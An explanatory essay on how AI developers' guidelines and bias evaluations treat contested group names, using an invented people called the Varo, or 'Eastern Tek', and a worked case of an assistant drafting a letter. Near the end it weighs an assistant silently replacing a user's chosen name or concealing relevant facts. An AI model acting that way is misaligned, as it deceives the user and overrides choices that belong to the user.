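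Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. In 2025, OpenAI also allowed developers to change the objective default, but not in ways that would introduce bias where users expect objectivity, especially in ChatGPT. The same model could therefore always write "Eastern Tek" in a government ministry's chatbot but give both names in ChatGPT.

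### What OpenAI's sample answers do with names

Some sample answers in the 2025 Spec use hedging devices that the rules never mention. When a user asks about ISIS, the approved answer uses the initials without "so-called" or any other hedge, adds "also known as the Islamic State of Iraq and Syria", and calls the group "a designated terrorist organization". The word "designated" shows that somebody made a decision but doesn't identify who made it. When a user is thinking of joining the group, the approved answer identifies who made the designation, including the United States, the United Nations and the European Union.

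The second answer is the better example to follow for attribution, and it resembles the wording the BBC adopted for Hamas in October 2023. But OpenAI had other aims besides neutrality. Both samples come from a section on violent extremism, and the first is praised in a comment beside it as "factual and discouraging". They are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would want a model to name a group that most people don't condemn.

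"So-called" appears in a sample about attempts to change the sexuality or gender identity of gay and trans people. The user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" is outdated and harmful, and the approved answer refers to *so-called "conversion therapy"*. This combines "so-called" with quotation marks, which Karve advises writers never to do. The hedge suits this request because the user wants an argument against the practice and has already put the term in quotation marks. Readers can also tell that the writer doubts the practice is a therapy. *So-called "Varo"* would not suit a simple question about who the Varo are, and readers could not tell what the writer doubted.

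In a third sample, a user wants to see propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI approves an answer that attributes the quotation to an antisemitic propaganda leaflet of the 1930s and rejects one that attributes it to "historical materials from the 1930s". Both answers use quotation marks and give a source, but "historical materials" hides the source's hostility. An assistant could make the same mistake with the Varo by attributing the name "Eastern Tek" to "official records" without saying that the state keeping the records is a party to the dispute.

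The description that accompanies a name can be a problem too. In one OpenAI example, a user asks what a jirga is. The approved answer calls it "a traditional council of elders" in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The rejected answer calls it "a tribal council" and adds that modern courts should probably replace it. OpenAI comments that the rejected answer is judgemental and shows no cultural respect. That certainly applies to the remark about courts, but it is less clear whether OpenAI would have accepted "tribal" alone.

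One of thezvi's criticisms of the 2026 version is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The samples about ISIS and conversion therapy are weak guides to naming for the same reason. OpenAI could assume that nearly all its readers would reject ISIS and that medical bodies reject conversion therapy, but it can't assume similar agreement about a people whose separate existence is disputed.

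Models don't always follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests that measure how closely models follow it, and call the Spec a "north star" that OpenAI is still bringing its systems closer to. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI published the October 2026 version, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect it.

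### Scare quotes in OpenAI's bias test

OpenAI's main test of political slant marks an answer down for putting a user's words in scare quotes. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". On border policy, the neutral question asks about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the most conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

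Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the answers for five kinds of bias. The right-hand column gives invented answers to a user who asks why the Eastern Tek "keep pretending to be a separate people". These answers would probably lose marks.

| Kind of bias | An answer that would probably count |
|---|---|
| User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond factual disagreement | Your "Eastern Tek" are a people with a name of their own. |
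| User escalation: amplifying the user's political stance | They invented a nationality to grab power. |
| Personal political expression: presenting a political opinion as the model's own | I think the state is right to refuse them self-government. |
| Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one legitimate view or leaving out others | An account of their ancestry taken only from the state |
| Political refusal: declining to answer without a valid reason | I can't discuss ethnic disputes. |

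Scare quotes are OpenAI's own example of user invalidation. This agrees with the experiments in which quotation marks slowed readers down and made them look for irony. But this part of the test covers only the user's words, not the group's. If the user writes "Eastern Tek" and the model replies with *so-called "Varo"*, the scare quotes belittle the name the user avoided, not the user's own phrasing, and a user hostile to the Varo might enjoy that.

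The grader could still penalise that reply as escalation or asymmetric coverage, but OpenAI's published definitions of those two don't mention names or punctuation, so it is uncertain whether a single hedge would count. A model that always hedged the name its user had not chosen could score well on invalidation, even though users on each side would see the other side's name treated as dubious.

The grader also has to recognise scare quotes, which Nádraská couldn't always do in newspaper reports. In *The state registers them as "Eastern Tek"*, the quotation marks only identify a term, and penalising them would discourage the attribution that OpenAI's 2025 rule on subjective terms calls for. OpenAI checked the grader's scores against reference answers but gives no separate figure for how well it handles quotation marks.

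Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst results for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's reference answers didn't score zero. The models were nearly objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but did worse on emotionally charged ones, particularly those with strongly liberal wording.

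User invalidation was rare. The models more often expressed opinions as their own, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's language. A user who writes "Eastern Tek" in anger is therefore probably more likely to get an answer that echoes the anger than one that mocks the name. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's ordinary responses showed any sign of political bias. The figure is low partly because people seldom ask politically slanted questions.

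OpenAI's detailed evaluation used American English. The company reports that early results from other regions showed the same main kinds of bias. This is somewhat reassuring, but loaded words differ between countries even when the kinds of bias are the same. A grader that recognizes "open border" as slanted in the United States may miss "Eastern Tek". The evaluation also left out answers that rely on web search, which matters for naming because a model that searches may copy whichever name its sources use.

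### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic tests for slant with pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help for opposite sides. A pair might request one essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and one in favour of the Republicans'. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, and the tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

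On the first and most important measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but Gemini and GPT-5 without one, so the comparison isn't perfectly equal. All six models date from 2025 and come from American companies, so the results can't show how the newest models behave or whether Chinese ones follow their government's rules on Taiwan.

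A model could do well on this test while hedging only one side's name. It might write long, detailed and well-supported essays for and against Varo self-government, but refer to "the so-called Varo" in the second and never hedge "Eastern Tek" in the first. The essays would still have the similar depth, engagement and evidence that the grader looks for. The measure of opposing views wouldn't necessarily help, since it is based on caveats and words such as "however" and "although". "So-called" is a caveat of a sort, though it doesn't tell the reader what the other side thinks.

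Anthropic notes that a test that measured only the length of answers would miss subtle bias in word choice, and that one with too many requirements would fail every model. Its published criteria don't single out names or quotation marks, and a grader might not notice them.

AI graders gave fairly consistent results. GPT-5's grades for even-handedness agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 92 per cent of individual cases, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another in 85 per cent. But consistent graders can miss the same dispute, and if neither model recognises that Varo readers resent "Eastern Tek", neither will mark the name as a problem.

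Users can also perceive a slant that developers' graders don't emphasise. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors asked people about the answers of popular AI models. Users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of them, and a small change to the prompt made many models give more neutral answers that more users trusted. The study concerned partisan slant, not group names, but asking people suits naming disputes better than using a grading model, because the most important information for a newspaper or an assistant is how Varo and Tek readers hear the words.

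Counting hedges would be simpler than either approach. In a fairness example from the 2025 Spec, a model marks the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem for two students, Mike and Maria, and has to give both the same score. A researcher could similarly send a model two versions of one question, changing only "Varo" to "Eastern Tek", and count the hedges on each name in each answer. The researcher would need to send each version many times, because a model's answers vary. The questions would have to be in the Varo and Tek languages as well as English, since a model may have learned the names from different texts in each.

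### A letter about the Eastern Tek villages

A user asks an assistant for help with a letter to the district office, which has stopped clearing snow from a mountain road. The user wants the office to keep "the road to the Eastern Tek villages" open. The assistant could handle the group's name in four ways.

| Approach | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Adopt the word | Please keep the road to the Eastern Tek villages open this winter. |
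| Replace it silently | Please keep the road to the Varo villages open this winter. |
| Mark it | Please keep the road to the so-called Eastern Tek villages open this winter. |
| Adopt it and add one note | The first version. Below the letter, to the user: "Eastern Tek" is the state's name for people who call themselves Varo. You may want to use "Varo" if they will read this too. |

The first draft would be hard to improve for the user's immediate purpose. The office keeps its records under "Eastern Tek", so the official will know which road needs clearing. The letter is also the user's speech, so whoever signs it is responsible for the name, and the assistant is more like a secretary taking dictation. On this view, the name merely refers to some villages, much as "Dartmouth" would still refer to the town if the river Dart changed course.

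OpenAI's general approach supports this. In its account of how it wrote the Spec, OpenAI says it wants models to follow applicable instructions from users even when some people might disagree with the result, because otherwise the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It would also be deciding what peoples should be called, and it has no more authority to do that than a newspaper does.

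The case against adopting the word depends on what the user knows. A volunteer from abroad may have copied "Eastern Tek" from a map. If a fluent assistant repeats the name without comment, the volunteer has reason to think it is the ordinary one, and may offend the village council by sending it a copy of the letter. The assistant could have prevented this with one sentence about the name. In 2025 OpenAI listed "concealment of relevant facts" among the ways a model might steer a user. That rule was aimed at models with their own agenda, but even if this assistant has none, the volunteer is just as uninformed.

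The name probably does not amount to a false premise. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified in August 2026 how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". If the user had written that the villagers "have always called themselves Tek", the assistant would have a factual error to correct. "The Eastern Tek villages" contains no such error, since the villages exist and the state does use that name for their inhabitants. An unhedged name may imply that it is the right word, but readers have little reason to infer that from a request for snow clearance.

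Across many conversations, an assistant that adopts each user's word would also reinforce whichever name was already dominant. If schools teach "Eastern Tek", most users will write it, and the assistant will repeat it far more often than "Varo", even with no built-in preference for either. An assistant that always wrote "Varo" would avoid this, but only because its developer had chosen a side for everyone, which seems harder to defend.

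Silent replacement has that fault, and it also deceives the user. Someone who doesn't reread the draft carefully will sign a letter with a name they didn't choose, and an official may take it as support for self-government. A passage from the 2026 Spec quoted by thezvi warns models against privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. A model may suggest that a user reconsider sending an angry email, for instance, but should leave the decision to the user. Changing "Varo" to "Eastern Tek" without telling the user would be just as bad, even if the aim was only to match the official register.

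Replacing a name could also reveal something private. In one of the new Spec's examples, a user orders pad Thai, and the model has seen in an old order confirmation that the user has a peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask before sharing this with a new restaurant. Suppose the assistant has seen from old emails that the letter-writer is Varo. The user may have deliberately written "Eastern Tek" to an official as a precaution. An assistant that changed the name out of respect could reveal to the official that the user is Varo.

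Adding "so-called" to the name is less deceptive, because the user can see the added word, but it makes the letter worse. The official reads "so-called Eastern Tek villages" as a jibe at the state's register from someone who wants a favour. Scare quotes would have the same effect. In the assistant's own reply to the user, they would probably also count as user invalidation under OpenAI's test.

The note is the best choice when the assistant has reason to think the user doesn't know about the dispute, or that Varo readers will see the letter. The user learns who uses which name and can decide between them, and the letter gets no longer. But many users won't need the note. A clerk who writes to the district office every day knows both names and would soon tire of the reminder, as NPR's listeners did. One note in a conversation is enough, and none is needed if the user has already mentioned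 the dispute.

To be fair, the assistant should give users on the other side a similar note. If someone writes "Varo" to the same office, it should mention that the state registers these people as Eastern Tek and that the official may look for that name. An assistant that added a note only for users of one name would be treating the other as normal. The note should also keep to facts about use, such as that the people call themselves Varo, without declaring either name correct. Sometimes the assistant can avoid the problem by suggesting the road's number instead, which a snow-plough driver might find more helpful than either name.

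An assistant speaks for itself when it answers a question, unlike when it drafts a letter for a user. If a user asks "Who are the Eastern Tek?", an answer that only repeats that name is incomplete. Whichever name the user typed, the reply should open with a sentence such as "The people whom the state registers as Eastern Tek call themselves Varo", which gives both names and shows why each exists. The assistant can then continue with the user's word, so that the user can follow easily.

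The assistant may also have instructions that the user can't see. If the district office runs the chatbot, it might require "Eastern Tek" in every letter, even when the user asks for "Varo". The 2025 Spec describes a similar case, in which a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. OpenAI wanted the model to say that it couldn't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. By the same reasoning, the chatbot should tell the user that it can't write "Varo" here before it offers a draft with "Eastern Tek". But OpenAI made an exception for instructions that a developer had explicitly marked as confidential, so if the office had done that, the user might never learn who chose the name in the letter.
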